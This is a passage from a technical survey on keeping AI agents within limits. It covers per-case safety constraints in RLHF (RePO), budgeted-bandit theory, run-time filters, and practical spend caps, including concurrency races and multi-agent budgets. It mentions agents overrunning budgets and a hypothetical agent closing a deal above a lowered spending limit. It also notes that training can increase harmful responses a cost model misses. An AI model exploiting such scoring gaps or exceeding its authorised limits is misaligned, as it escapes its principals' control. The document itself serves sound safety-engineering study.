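Safe RLHF allows this kind of offsetting because it limits only the average of its cost scores, which are positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". In its example, a language model answers two prompts with responses that have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint even though the second response is unsafe. The first response would have been just as acceptable at −1, and its extra margin doesn't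 help the person who receives the second.

Peng and colleagues then showed the effect in training. They began with a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer, because the model already met the constraint and so nothing in the method raised the penalty.

Their alternative, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) before taking the average. In the example, −10 becomes 0 and 5 stays 5, so the average rises to 2.5, above the limit of zero. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if every number is zero, so every case must now meet the limit.

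In each round of training, RePO sorts the model's responses into safe and unsafe. For the safe ones it counts only helpfulness. For the unsafe ones it counts helpfulness minus λ times cost, divided by 1 + λ to keep the two groups on a similar scale. It then updates the penalty:

λ ← min(λ + α × average of max(C, 0), λ_max)

Like the multiplier in the heating experiment, this λ can rise but never fall, and it has a ceiling. Peng and colleagues point out that it is not a true Lagrange multiplier. Strong duality, the property that justifies the Lagrangian method, usually requires some policy that stays strictly below the limit, and no policy can have an average cost below zero once the negative costs are removed. If the model cannot avoid every unsafe response, λ will end at its ceiling and act as a fixed penalty.

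### What RePO costs in helpfulness

Peng and colleagues applied RePO to two small language models and compared it with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, another method that limits average cost. They measured helpfulness with a reward model, and safety with both the cost model and OpenAI's GPT-4 as a judge.

| Model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
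|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, at the start | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| with Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| with SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| with RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, at the start | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| with Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| with SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| with RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

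Alpaca trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost of −12.50, far below the limit of zero, but 9% of its responses were still unsafe. It would have met even a limit of −12, so tightening the limit on an average is a poor way to remove individual unsafe answers.

RePO did not make either model less helpful than it was at the start. On Llama, SACPO gained 2.74 points more helpfulness than RePO, but its average cost of 4.12 exceeded even the average limit, and almost half its responses were unsafe. RePO beat Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and safety, even though a per-case constraint rules out more policies than an average one and so could never allow more helpfulness under ideal training. Safe RLHF probably gave up more helpfulness than its constraint required, since its average costs ended far below zero. RePO, by contrast, stops penalising a response once it is safe.

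The cost model that judged the finished models was also used to train them, which may make the results look better than they are. GPT-4, used as a separate judge, also ranked RePO first but rated only 72% and 69% of RePO's responses safe. Part of the gap between the two measures may come from the prompts, because GPT-4 judged a largely different set. By either measure, RePO still gave some unsafe responses, so training under a per-case constraint did not guarantee safety in every case.

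### Firmer guarantees about the average

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also uses a rectified penalty, but averages the costs before rectifying. Its penalty is λ × max(average cost − d, 0), where d is the cost limit and λ is fixed. For the two responses with costs of −10 and 5 and a limit of zero, this penalty is zero, whereas RePO's is 2.5λ. The paper states that its method enforces safety in expectation and not for each sample, on the grounds that a worst-case constraint on every response is too brittle to train with.

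In return, it bounds how far the best policy can exceed the limit. Suppose that no policy can gain more than R in reward by breaking the limit. The best policy under the penalty then exceeds the limit by at most R/λ, since the penalty for any larger excess would outweigh the gain. With R = 10 and λ = 100, the average cost is at most 0.1 over the limit. The bound applies only to the best possible policy, which training may not find. The experiments also use a moderate λ that the researchers set without knowing R, so the bound can't be used to calculate how far the trained models could exceed the limit.

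The held-out test that Chittepu and colleagues use also concerns only an average. A developer could learn more from this test by counting each unsafe response as 1 and each safe one as 0, since the average would then be the rate of unsafe responses. If 300 test prompts produced no unsafe response, the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. This works only if the test prompts resemble those in deployment, which they won't if people search for prompts that defeat the model's safety training.

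### Showing the policy what remains

State augmentation, the idea behind budgeted Markov decision processes, adds the unspent budget to the policy's input. Sauté RL, a 2022 method, applies this to safety costs and is designed to satisfy the limit with probability one instead of on average.

As with Lamb and colleagues' agents, the information helps only if the agent has learned during training how to use it. Both of Kwon and colleagues' agents had it and still overspent. One reason may be that A-Lag predicts only the immediate cost of an action, so it cannot allow for later costs. The count must also be up to date, or the policy will act as if money it has already spent were still available.

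### Overriding the policy at run time

A run-time filter checks each action before it takes effect and replaces any that fail. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda et al., 2026) compared such a filter with a learned penalty. The agents balanced a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a simulated drone, and earned more reward the longer they waited between control updates. Before each action, the filter predicted how far the system would tilt. If the predicted tilt crossed a threshold, the filter switched to a standard balancing controller and the shortest waiting time. The comparison agent had no filter and instead received a Lagrangian penalty whenever the predicted tilt crossed the same threshold.

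The filter prevented violations by blocking any action that failed the check. The best versions of the penalised agent had violation rates of up to 35%, and the rate on the drone was 59% by the end of training. The penalised agent also performed worse, with waiting times 21% to 52% shorter. The filter seems to have helped the agent learn by letting it try long waits without losing control. When Haroon and colleagues removed the filter, average waiting times fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8.

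These results depend on a good model of the system. The formal guarantee applies only when the agent keeps the system near a known balance point, where a simple linear model predicts its motion well, and the backup controller is strong enough to correct it. Even then, it shows only that a mathematical measure of distance from balance doesn't increase under the backup controller, not that the tilt stays below the threshold. For a more complex drone, with 12 state variables, the guarantee fails at the shortest waiting time the researchers chose. In that experiment the filter never had to intervene, and an agent with only a learned penalty also had no violations. So penalties can work, but a lack of violations in tests doesn't guarantee that there will be none in other situations.

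A payment cap is an unusually simple filter because the price is normally known before the purchase and declining a payment is usually safe. A filter for emails or database changes would have to predict the harm each could do, which is much harder. Blocking an action can also cause harm, as it would if a drone's filter simply stopped the motors in flight.

### When the cost function is wrong

All these methods need a cost function that recognises the harm in question. *Safe RLHF*'s cost model sometimes fails at this. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that the model rated the response "No—social engineering is dangerous and unethical; do not attempt it" as unsafe, with a score of 0.70. The paper attributes such errors partly to the model's sensitivity to words like "unethical", regardless of context.

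The mix of comparisons and labels in the training data may add to the problem. Five responses to a prompt give ten possible comparisons but only five labels, and the imbalance grows with the number of responses. If a safe response is compared with even safer ones, the comparisons can push its score above zero even though it is labelled safe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* trains a cost model on labels alone and reports about 92% agreement with human judgements of safety.

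A per-case constraint makes some of these errors more serious. Under an average constraint, a margin of safety in other cases can offset a false alarm. RePO penalizes every false alarm, so training may discourage the model from giving a good refusal. Missing a harmful response is more dangerous. If the cost model gives a harmful response a score of −1, RePO treats it as safe and trains the model only to make it more helpful. A high-confidence test would also count it as safe, as would a filter that relied on the same score. Training may even make such responses more common, since they can earn reward without adding to the recorded cost.

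## What do budgeted bandits guarantee?

The methods in the previous two sections train an agent to respect a limit, but the agent may still exceed it. Another branch of learning theory starts with a hard budget. The agent learns while it spends and must stop when a resource runs out, so the open question is how much reward it loses by learning under that limit.

This work builds on the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). An agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options without knowing their average rewards. After each choice it sees only that option's reward, so it has to divide its choices between exploring, to learn what the options are worth, and exploiting the ones that seem best. Its regret is how much less total reward it can expect from its method than it could have expected with full knowledge.

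*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) added budgets to this problem. Each choice brings a reward and uses some of one or more resources, and the agent learns both amounts only afterwards. Play ends after a fixed number of rounds, called the horizon, or as soon as the total use of any resource exceeds its budget. The agent can also take a null action, which takes a round but earns no reward and uses no resources.

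No choice uses more than one unit of a resource, so the total can exceed the budget by at most one unit. A stricter version rules out any action that might exceed the budget, and Badanidiyuru and colleagues note that this does not significantly change their results.

The limit applies to the agent's actual total, not to an average over many episodes as in a constrained Markov decision process. *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) extends this kind of limit to reinforcement learning, with a single budget covering all the episodes in which the agent learns.

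### A hundred questions and $60

Suppose an agent has 100 questions to answer and may spend $60 on language models. For each question it can use a large model, which costs $1 and earns 1 point, or a small model, which costs $0.20 and earns 0.4 points. Its null action is to leave a question unanswered.

If the agent uses only the large model, it runs out of money after 60 questions and earns 60 points. If it uses only the small model, it answers all 100 questions for $20 and earns 40 points. The best plan uses each model for 50 questions. This costs $50 + $10 = $60 and earns 50 + 20 = 70 points.

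An algorithm that looks for the single best option could therefore earn at most 60 points here. Budgeted bandit algorithms have to look for the best mixture of options, which is much harder than the ordinary bandit problem.

### What a dollar and a question are worth

A price for each resource shows why no plan can earn more than 70. Let p be the price of a dollar and q the price of a question, both in points. Set them so that each model earns exactly the value of what it uses:

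p + q = 1 (large model)

0.2p + q = 0.4 (small model)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.8p = 0.6, so p = 0.75 and q = 0.25. With these values, the agent's starting resources are worth 60 × 0.75 + 100 × 0.25 = 70 points. Neither model earns more than the resources it uses are worth, so no plan can earn more than 70 points.

The prices also show what a change in the budget is worth. Switching a question from the small model to the large one costs an extra $0.80 and earns an extra 0.6 points, so another dollar is worth 0.75 points. The agent can also use the prices to rule out other options. For example, a medium-sized model that cost $0.50 and earned 0.5 points would use resources worth 0.625 points, so the agent would lose 0.125 points with each use.

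Prices depend on which resource is scarce:

| Budget | Large model | Small model | Points | Price of a dollar | Price of a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| $60 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| $120 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 |

These prices are Lagrange multipliers, and by complementary slackness a resource that the best plan does not use up has a price of zero.

If the supply of questions were unlimited, money would be the only constraint, and the agent should use the small model 300 times, because it earns 2 points per dollar and the large model earns only 1. *Knapsack based Optimal Policies for Budget–Limited Multi–Armed Bandits* (Tran-Thanh, Chapman and colleagues, 2012) studies this case for an agent that knows what each option costs but not what reward it gives. The paper's simpler method always picks the option with the highest plausible reward per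 unit of cost. The method never exceeds the budget, and its regret grows only with the logarithm of the budget.

### How an algorithm learns the prices

In practice the agent doesn't know the average rewards and costs, so it can't calculate the prices in advance. Primal-dual algorithms learn the prices while they learn about the options. The one that Badanidiyuru and colleagues propose tries each option once and then repeats three steps:

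1. For each option, take the highest plausible reward and the lowest plausible use of each resource, given the results so far.
2. Choose the option with the highest ratio of reward to resource cost at current prices.
3. Raise the price of each resource according to how much of it the chosen option is estimated to use.

The optimistic estimates in the first step make the agent explore, because an option it has rarely tried still has a wide range of plausible values. The third step multiplies each price by (1 + ε)^use, where ε is a small number that depends on the budget.

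In the example, suppose for simplicity that one trial of each model reveals its exact reward and cost. The algorithm rescales time so that both resources have a budget of 60, which means that each question uses 0.6 units of time. The correct price of money is then 1.8 times the price of time. Both prices start at 1, so the price of money is too low, and the agent chooses the large model. Each use raises the price of money relative to the price of time, and after 15 uses the ratio passes 1.8. The agent then switches to the small model, which lowers the ratio, and alternates between the two from then on. After 90 questions it has earned 67.2 points and has $0.40 left, too little for the large model, which it would choose next. It has earned 2.8 points less than the best plan would have, mostly because it overused the large model while the price of money was too low.

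Other versions are closer to the multiplier rule from constrained reinforcement learning. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) uses much the same rule, but adds an uncertainty bonus to each action's score and sets a consumption target for each round. *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2018) treats the process as a game between two learning algorithms, where one chooses actions and the other chooses which resource's use to penalize.

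### The main theorem

Badanidiyuru and colleagues proved that the regret of their primal-dual algorithm is at most a constant times

√log(dT) × (√(m × OPT) + OPT × √(m/B)) + m × log(dT) × log(T)

Here m is the number of options, T the number of rounds, d the number of resources including time, and B the smallest budget. OPT is the highest total reward calculated from the true averages, which was 70 in the example. No policy has a higher expected total reward, even one that adapts to its remaining budget.

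The theorem requires finitely many options, and the agent must know the horizon and the budgets. Each time the agent chooses an option, the reward and resource use must be a fresh random draw from a distribution that depends only on that option, not on the time or the agent's earlier choices. Rewards and resource use must lie between 0 and 1, after rescaling if necessary.

The bound is useful mainly for long tasks. The theorem leaves the constant unspecified, but setting it to 1 gives an idea of the scale. The table applies the formula to the two-model example and to larger versions of it:

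| Questions | Budget | Best total | Bound on regret | Share of best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $60 | 70 | 105 | more than all of it |
| 10,000 | $6,000 | 7,000 | about 960 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | $600,000 | 700,000 | about 9,800 | 1.4% |

The bound guarantees nothing for 100 questions, although the algorithm did well in the simplified run. Few principals will have a task with a million similar choices, so for most deployed agents the theorem is more useful as evidence that the method is sound than as a forecast of its losses.

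After the change of units, B is the number of times the budget could cover the most expensive action. If a purchasing agent has $2,000 and a single order can cost up to $500, B is only 4. With two options (m = 2), the term OPT × √(m/B) is then 71% of OPT.

No algorithm can do much better than this in general. Badanidiyuru and colleagues also proved that for any number of options, smallest budget and best total, there is a problem on which every algorithm loses about as much as the bound allows, apart from logarithmic factors. *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case Analysis* (Sankararaman and Slivkins, 2020) shows that regret can grow much more slowly, with the logarithm of T, if there is only one resource besides time and the best plan relies on a single option. That result doesn't cover the example, because the best plan there uses two models.

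### When the future may differ from the past

The theorem covers the stochastic setting, where rewards and costs vary randomly around fixed averages. In the adversarial setting, rewards and costs can follow any sequence, including one designed to defeat the algorithm. The difference matters for an agent that buys things, because sellers may change their prices in response to its behaviour.

Immorlica and colleagues show the difficulty with a simple example. An agent has 100 rounds and a budget of 50. In each round, it can spend 1 on an option or pass. The option gives a reward of 0.5 in each of the first 50 rounds. In the last 50, it gives either 1 every time or nothing, and the agent can't know in advance which. If the agent spends its budget early, it may miss the better rewards, but if it saves, it may get nothing.

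Guarantees for budgeted bandits compare the agent's earnings with those of the best fixed mixture, which uses an option with the same probability in every round. Suppose the agent has a budget of 50 for 100 rounds, and the option costs 1 per use and pays 0.5 in the first half. If the option pays 1 in the second half, the best mixture uses it half the time and earns 37.5. If it pays nothing in the second half, the best mixture uses it every round until the money runs out and earns 25. An agent that spends 40 in the first half earns 30 in the first case and 20 in the second, which is 80% of the benchmark in both. Spending more or less than 40 early on would lower its share in one of the two cases. No algorithm can therefore guarantee more than 80%, even in a longer game with a proportionally larger budget.

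The guaranteed share is even smaller in harder examples. Immorlica and colleagues proved that in the worst case it shrinks in proportion to 1/log T, and gave an algorithm that achieves this rate. The agent still stays within its hard budget in these examples, but it may earn only a small part of what was possible.

A principal can get a better guarantee by comparing the agent only with strategies that spend at a similar pace. In *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning*, Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026) fix a spending schedule and consider F strategies whose cumulative spending never differs from it by more than D. They give an algorithm whose regret against the best of these over T rounds is at most a constant times D√log F + √(T log F), and prove that this is the best possible rate. As long as D is small compared with T, the regret per round becomes negligible in a long task.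 But the algorithm needs to see every option's reward and spending in each round, including those of options it didn't choose. The guarantee also doesn't compare the agent with a strategy that saves most of its budget for the end.

Removing the horizon also makes the problem easier. *Unifying the stochastic and the adversarial Bandits with Knapsack* (Rangi, Franceschetti and Tran-Thanh, 2018) assumes that every action has some minimum cost and that play continues until the budget runs out. The agent then can't save its budget by waiting, and its regret against the best single action grows only with the square root of the budget. Large individual costs weaken this result. With a budget of 10,000 and actions that may cost 1,000 each, the unavoidable loss is on the order of 1,000, compared with 100 when costs are small.

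### Budgets that forbid early spending

A total budget lets the agent spend everything at the start. Elumar, Tekin and Yağan (2025), in *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks*, also require that total spending after every round t be at most c × t, where c is a fixed allowance per round. For the agent with 100 questions, c is $0.60, so it can spend at most $6 on the first ten questions.

This requirement does not necessarily reduce the reward. If the agent used the large model for the first 50 questions, it would have spent $50 when the limit was $30. If it alternates between the two models, starting with the small one, it has spent $0.20 of the allowed $0.60 after one question and $1.20 of $1.20 after two. It stays within the limit throughout and still earns 70 points. The requirement is more restrictive when purchases are large. If the firm's $2,000 monthly budget were released in equal daily amounts,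 the purchasing agent could not place a $500 order until the eighth day.

When costs are uncertain, the agent has to skip the round by taking the null action whenever the highest possible cost would break the limit. A standard algorithm with this check added tends to spend right up to the limit and then has to skip many rounds. Elumar and colleagues' algorithm spends a little less than its allowance to build up a reserve. In a simulation with eight options, it skipped far fewer rounds. But because it explored more at the start, it needed about 1.4 million rounds to overtake the standard algorithm.

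For any fixed problem, the algorithm's regret grows with log T, even if the best plan mixes options. The bound also depends on how far each option's average cost is from the allowance, and it becomes useless as that difference approaches zero.

### Limits on losses against a safe default

A spending limit doesn't prevent an agent from earning far less than the method it replaced. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) sets a floor on reward. One of the agent's options is the default, such as a company's current website, and the agent's total reward must always be at least 1 − α times what the default would have earned. With α = 0.1, the company can never earn more than 10% less than it would have with the default.

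The agent first builds up a margin above the floor by using the default. Suppose the default earns 0.5 a round and α is 0.1, so the floor rises by 0.45 a round. Each use of the default adds 0.05 to the margin, while a trial of an option that earns nothing subtracts 0.45. The agent needs nine rounds of the default to offset one such trial. Wu and colleagues' algorithm tries another option only if the total would stay above the floor even under a pessimistic estimate of the result.

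Apart from logarithmic factors, the floor adds regret proportional to K/(αμ₀), where K is the number of alternatives, α is the permitted loss, and μ₀ is the default's average reward. Lowering the permitted loss from 10% to 1% makes this term ten times larger. Wu and colleagues also proved that some added regret of this kind is unavoidable.

The floor on total reward holds only with high probability. In the stochastic setting, it applies to the options' average rewards, so bad luck can take the actual total below it. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter version in which the expected reward must stay above the floor in each round, so good rounds can't make up for a bad one.

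### What the proofs cover

In bandits with knapsacks, the spending limit holds because play stops when the budget runs out. It would hold even for an agent that chose at random, however rewards and costs behave, provided that the meter is accurate, the stop takes effect at once and the maximum cost of a single action is known. The theorem adds a bound on how much expected reward the agent loses because it has to learn.

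Stopping is also harmless in the model, because the agent keeps the points for every question it answered before the money ran out. A half-finished database migration may be worth less than one that never started, and a reward that adds up over rounds doesn't capture that.

The theorem does not bound harm that appears in neither the reward nor the cost. Suppose each use of the small model also exposed a stranger's private data. The points, costs and prices in the example would stay the same, so the best plan would still use the small model 50 times, and an agent that followed it would have zero regret.

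If exposure can be measured, it can be added to the model as another resource with its own budget, and adding resources barely weakens the bound. But the bound gets much weaker when any one budget is small, and a limit on serious harm would normally be very small. With two options (m = 2) and a limit of five exposures (B = 5), the term OPT × √(m/B) is already 63% of OPT. The agent also has to try an option to discover that it causes exposures, and play stops only after the total has passed the limit, which is too late if even one exposure is unacceptable.

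## Can the limit on a deployed agent be made hard?

In bandits with knapsacks, play stops the moment the budget runs out, and the agent knows the most that any action can consume. Often neither is true of a deployed agent. It learns the exact cost of a call to a language model only when the answer arrives, it may have several calls running at once, and the system that enforces its limit may be using figures that are minutes old.

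### Where a limit can act on one paid call

Suppose an agent has a budget of $1.00 for model calls and has spent $0.90. It is about to send a prompt of 20,000 tokens to a model that costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The prompt will cost $0.06. The length of the answer is unknown, but the request can limit it to, say, 4,000 tokens, which would cost at most another $0.06. The call can cost up to $0.12, but if the model writes only 1,000 tokens, it costs $0.075.

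A limit can act at three points:

- **Before the call.** Software between the agent and the model sets aside the full $0.12 and sends the request only if that amount fits. This is reservation. Only $0.10 is left, so the software refuses the call, although it would have brought the total to just $0.975. When a call does go ahead, the software later replaces the reservation with the actual cost and frees the rest.
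- **After the call.** The software checks only whether the recorded total is below $1.00. It allows this call, and then another of the same size that brings the total to $1.05. After that it refuses.
- **At the billing account.** The provider adds up the charges and blocks the account at the limit. This also covers stolen keys and faulty software, but usage figures can take minutes or hours to reach the billing system.

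If an agent makes calls one at a time, checking the limit after each call keeps any overrun below the cost of one call. Ye and Tan (2026) propose a framework that works this way in *Agent Contracts*, and acknowledge that it can't stop a single expensive call, only the calls that follow. Against a loop of thousands of cheap calls, this works nearly as well as reserving budget before each call.

Many agent frameworks limit the number of steps instead, which is a poor measure of spending. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) gave an agent stuck in a retry loop a cap of $0.02 and ran it 30 times under each of five existing mechanisms. Three counted steps or turns, and two tallied spending after each call. All five overspent in every run, while Khan's own library, which reserves money before each call, never did. In another test, with a cap of about half a cent, step counters let the overspending reach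 about 14 times the cap.

### Calls that pass the check together

Now suppose the agent starts ten of these calls at once when the recorded total is $0.90. Each check finds a total below $1.00, so all ten go ahead. Together they cost $0.75, and the agent ends up at $1.65. If up to n calls can run at once and none can cost more than c, a limit of B that acts after the call guarantees only that

total spending < B + n × c

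Ten simultaneous calls of up to $0.12 each can bring total spending to $2.20, more than double the budget. Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, the documentation for a gateway that passes requests on to model providers, warns that a burst of simultaneous requests can exceed the limit because the gateway records the cost of each request only after it finishes.

Reservation prevents overspending only if the software checks the balance and reserves the money in a single indivisible step. Suppose $0.20 is left and two calls each need $0.12. If both read the balance before either records its reservation, both pass the check and together they commit $0.24.

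Khan tested this with an agent that delegated work to three sub-agents, which each made one model call at the same time. Each call actually cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the software estimated at most 31. In the version without a lock, each sub-agent checked the shared budget, waited for the model's answer and only then recorded what it had spent.

| Version | Cap | Runs over the cap | Calls allowed per run | Average spending |
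|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, no lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared budget, locked reservation | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 23 |
| Budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget split three ways | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 | 69 |

Another version with a locked reservation, written in a different programming language and tested with a shorter prompt, also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs.

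The model's randomness setting was zero, so the 30 runs were nearly identical. They show how the failure happens, but not how often it happens in practice. With a cap of 69 or more, the unlocked version would have stayed within budget every time, and its programmer might never have noticed the fault.

The safe versions did less work. The locked version allowed only one call, because two reservations of 31 come to 62, which exceeds the budget of 60. Two calls would have used only 46, at 23 each. If a second sub-agent had waited for the first call to finish, it could have made its own call, since 23 + 31 = 54. The split version gave each sub-agent 20, less than the estimate of 31, so none of them could make a call.

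Khan wrote the split versions in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject a program that uses the same value twice. A programmer who accidentally gives one budget to two sub-agents gets an error before the program runs, so nobody has to remember to use the lock. The compiler check added nothing for a single agent, where a four-line Python counter with the same estimates did equally well.

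### A catalogue of 63 overruns

The same mistake turns up in real projects. Khan searched fault reports on GitHub for cases of overspending by agents. The search covered agent projects that at least 1,000 users had starred and that either offered a budget setting or already had a report of runaway costs. Using terms such as "infinite loop", "runaway" and "token limit", Khan found 167 candidate reports and kept 110. Of these, 63 are confirmed overruns in 21 projects between 2023 and April 2026. The other 47 are mostly requests for a limit or developers' acknowledgements that one was missing or broken.

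Khan sorted all 110 entries, not just the 63 overruns, by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that users could not see properly | 22 | 9 |
| Prompts that kept growing | 13 | 7 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 | 5 |
| No budget control at all | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 | 3 |
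| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

A fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cost one user $235 in four days. In another case, a component meant to monitor an agent's work was itself expensive because it sent up to two million tokens to a model in a single call.

A second person classified the entries independently. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means they always agree. It was 0.837 for whether an entry was a fixed fault, an unfixed fault, a developer's statement or a feature request, but only 0.44 for the mechanisms, so the counts in the table are approximate. A retry loop inside a team of agents could be classified under retries or delegation. The kappa of 0.837 doesn't directly validate the count of 63 confirmed overruns, because Khan decided which entries to include in that count separately from the labels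 that the raters compared.

The catalogue shows that overruns recur in many independently built projects. It can't show how common they are, because Khan chose projects partly for having budget problems and doesn't know how many deployments had none. As a check, Khan looked at 20 popular agent projects without filtering for budget problems and found likely cases in 12. One person classified the reports, often from only the title and first comment. Khan also found no case where a fix arrived before a user had an overrun, but fault reports would be expected to show this, since people rarely report a fault before it causes an overrun.

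### What certainty costs

Each reservation has to cover the most that the call could cost. Khan's default method estimates the prompt's length from its size in bytes, adds a safety margin and assumes that the answer will be as long as the request allows. It typically set aside four to six times what the call actually cost. At six times, a company running 1,000 sessions a day at an average of $0.50 each would reserve $3,000 a day to spend $500. The unspent money is released after each call, but until then no other call can use it.

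In a test with a real agent framework, 40 tasks shared a budget capped at $0.05. The software allowed 22 tasks, which cost $0.0404 in total, and refused the other 18. The allowed tasks cost about $0.0018 on average, but each needed around $0.01 free before it could start, so almost a fifth of the budget could not be spent. Without a cap, the 40 tasks would have cost an estimated $0.073.

Better estimates recover most of this. A method that adjusts to past calls roughly halved the prompt's typical margin of error, to 2.11 times the actual cost, without adding delay. Counting the prompt with the exact tokenizer cut the reservation to 1.0–1.1 times the cost, but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. For an agent that makes hundreds of calls in a row, that could add several minutes.

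Some models also generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and the provider charges for it. Khan reports that this reasoning can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. If the maximum in the request covers only the visible part, the $0.12 in the earlier example is no longer an upper bound. To fix this, the provider must enforce a separate limit on reasoning, which the software can then include in its reservation. For models with extended reasoning, Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

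### Dividing one budget among several agents

A limit on each agent does not limit the group. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others, each allowed to buy one. Both obey their limits, and the principal gets two items. Cloudflare's gateway can give each agent a separate budget, but ten agents with $10 each can spend $100 unless the customer adds a rule for the total.

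*Agent Contracts* rules this out with a conservation law. If a parent agent has a budget of B and gives its sub-agents allowances b₁, b₂ and so on, then

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ ≤ B

The parent normally keeps 10–15% in reserve, and anything a sub-agent leaves unspent returns to a common pool. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, applies the same rule to what the parent has left, and adds that a sub-agent's permissions may not be broader or last longer than its parent's. It also requires the accounting to be indivisible, for the reason Khan's test shows. When the agents run on several machines, this requires a shared reservation service, which Khan describes but has not built.

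Ye and Tan tested conservation on 50 research topics. Three agents worked in sequence to gather material, analyse it and write a report, sharing 100,000 tokens. Their allowances never added up to more than that total, but in one run an agent allowed 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it. Ye and Tan count this as a success for enforcement, since the software detected and stopped a runaway agent. But the overrun also shows that the conservation law limits only what the parent allocates, not what the sub-agents use. A 15% reserve would not have covered the extra 16,000 tokens, so the group could have exceeded its total if the other two agents had used their full shares.

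Their best-known result comes from a different experiment, in which one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. On 70 programming problems, contracts cut average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, while the success rate went from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The token limit was 50,000, far above either average, so it probably stopped few runs. The agents under contract were also told how much of their budget was left and could revise their code at most three times instead of six. These differences seem likelier to explain most of the reduction. The limits were most useful against very long runs. Without them, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average, which suggests there were a few such runs.

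### Actions that accounting cannot undo

A late record of a model call costs the principal some money. When the agent places orders, sends emails or changes databases, a late record arrives after the action, and correcting the record doesn't undo the action.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that sits between agents and the outside world and handles each external action in stages. It records what the agent intends to do and reserves the most budget the action could use. Then it checks the agent's permissions again, carries out the action, records the result, and replaces the reservation with the amount used. Zhang distinguishes this from a simple check in advance, which refuses an action that doesn't fit the budget but reserves nothing for one that does. If the accounting fails after the action, the action is not undone, and the reservation stays recorded as unresolved.

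The difficult case is an action with an unknown result. Suppose the workshop's purchasing agent orders a $600 printer and the connection drops before the supplier replies. If the software treats the order as failed, it frees the $600 and the agent may buy a second printer. If it treats the order as successful, the $600 may stay reserved for an order that failed. Zhang's software takes the cautious approach of not repeating the action and charging the full reservation if it can't find out what was used.

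Zhou and Zhang likewise recommend keeping the item reserved until the supplier confirms what happened. Online services often prevent duplicate orders by giving each order an identifier that stays the same when the software retries. This works less well with an agent, which may respond to a dropped connection by splitting the order or switching to another supplier. The new order then has a new identifier, so nobody recognises it as a repeat.

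Even an exact record may not match the bill. Agent libOS counts a model call once even if the software had to send it several times, and Zhang notes that its counters don't measure the provider's charges or money spent.

### A limit that has since been lowered

A limit can also fail when it is changed but the agent keeps using the old one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a hypothetical company that authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, someone at the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the permissions system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

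A payment cap of $10,000 might block the transfer, but the company could still owe the seller the money. The seller has an agreement and may already have set the hardware aside, so the company has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. The meter could be accurate in this case, because the error is in the number its reading is compared with.

Reid and colleagues recommend rechecking an agent's authority at every consequential action, with a confirmation just before a deal and a cooling-off period after it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* suggests permissions that expire quickly, so that an agent that has lost contact can't rely on an old one for long. Of these measures, only the cooling-off period helps once the agent has committed. Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing an agent's credentials does not cancel a request it has already submitted. Only the service that received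 the request can cancel it.

### What the providers' own limits do

Providers use similar words for controls that behave very differently. Their documentation describes these:

| Control | What happens at the set amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API, spend alert | The customer gets a notification and requests continue |
| OpenAI API, hard spend limit | Affected requests fail with an error |
| OpenAI workspace, monthly limit per user | Further use stops, but a task may finish slightly over |
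| Google Gemini API, project spend cap | The cap takes effect about ten minutes late |
| Google Cloud, spend cap | The service pauses after a delay |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway, spend limit | Requests fail, or go to a cheaper model if the customer prefers |

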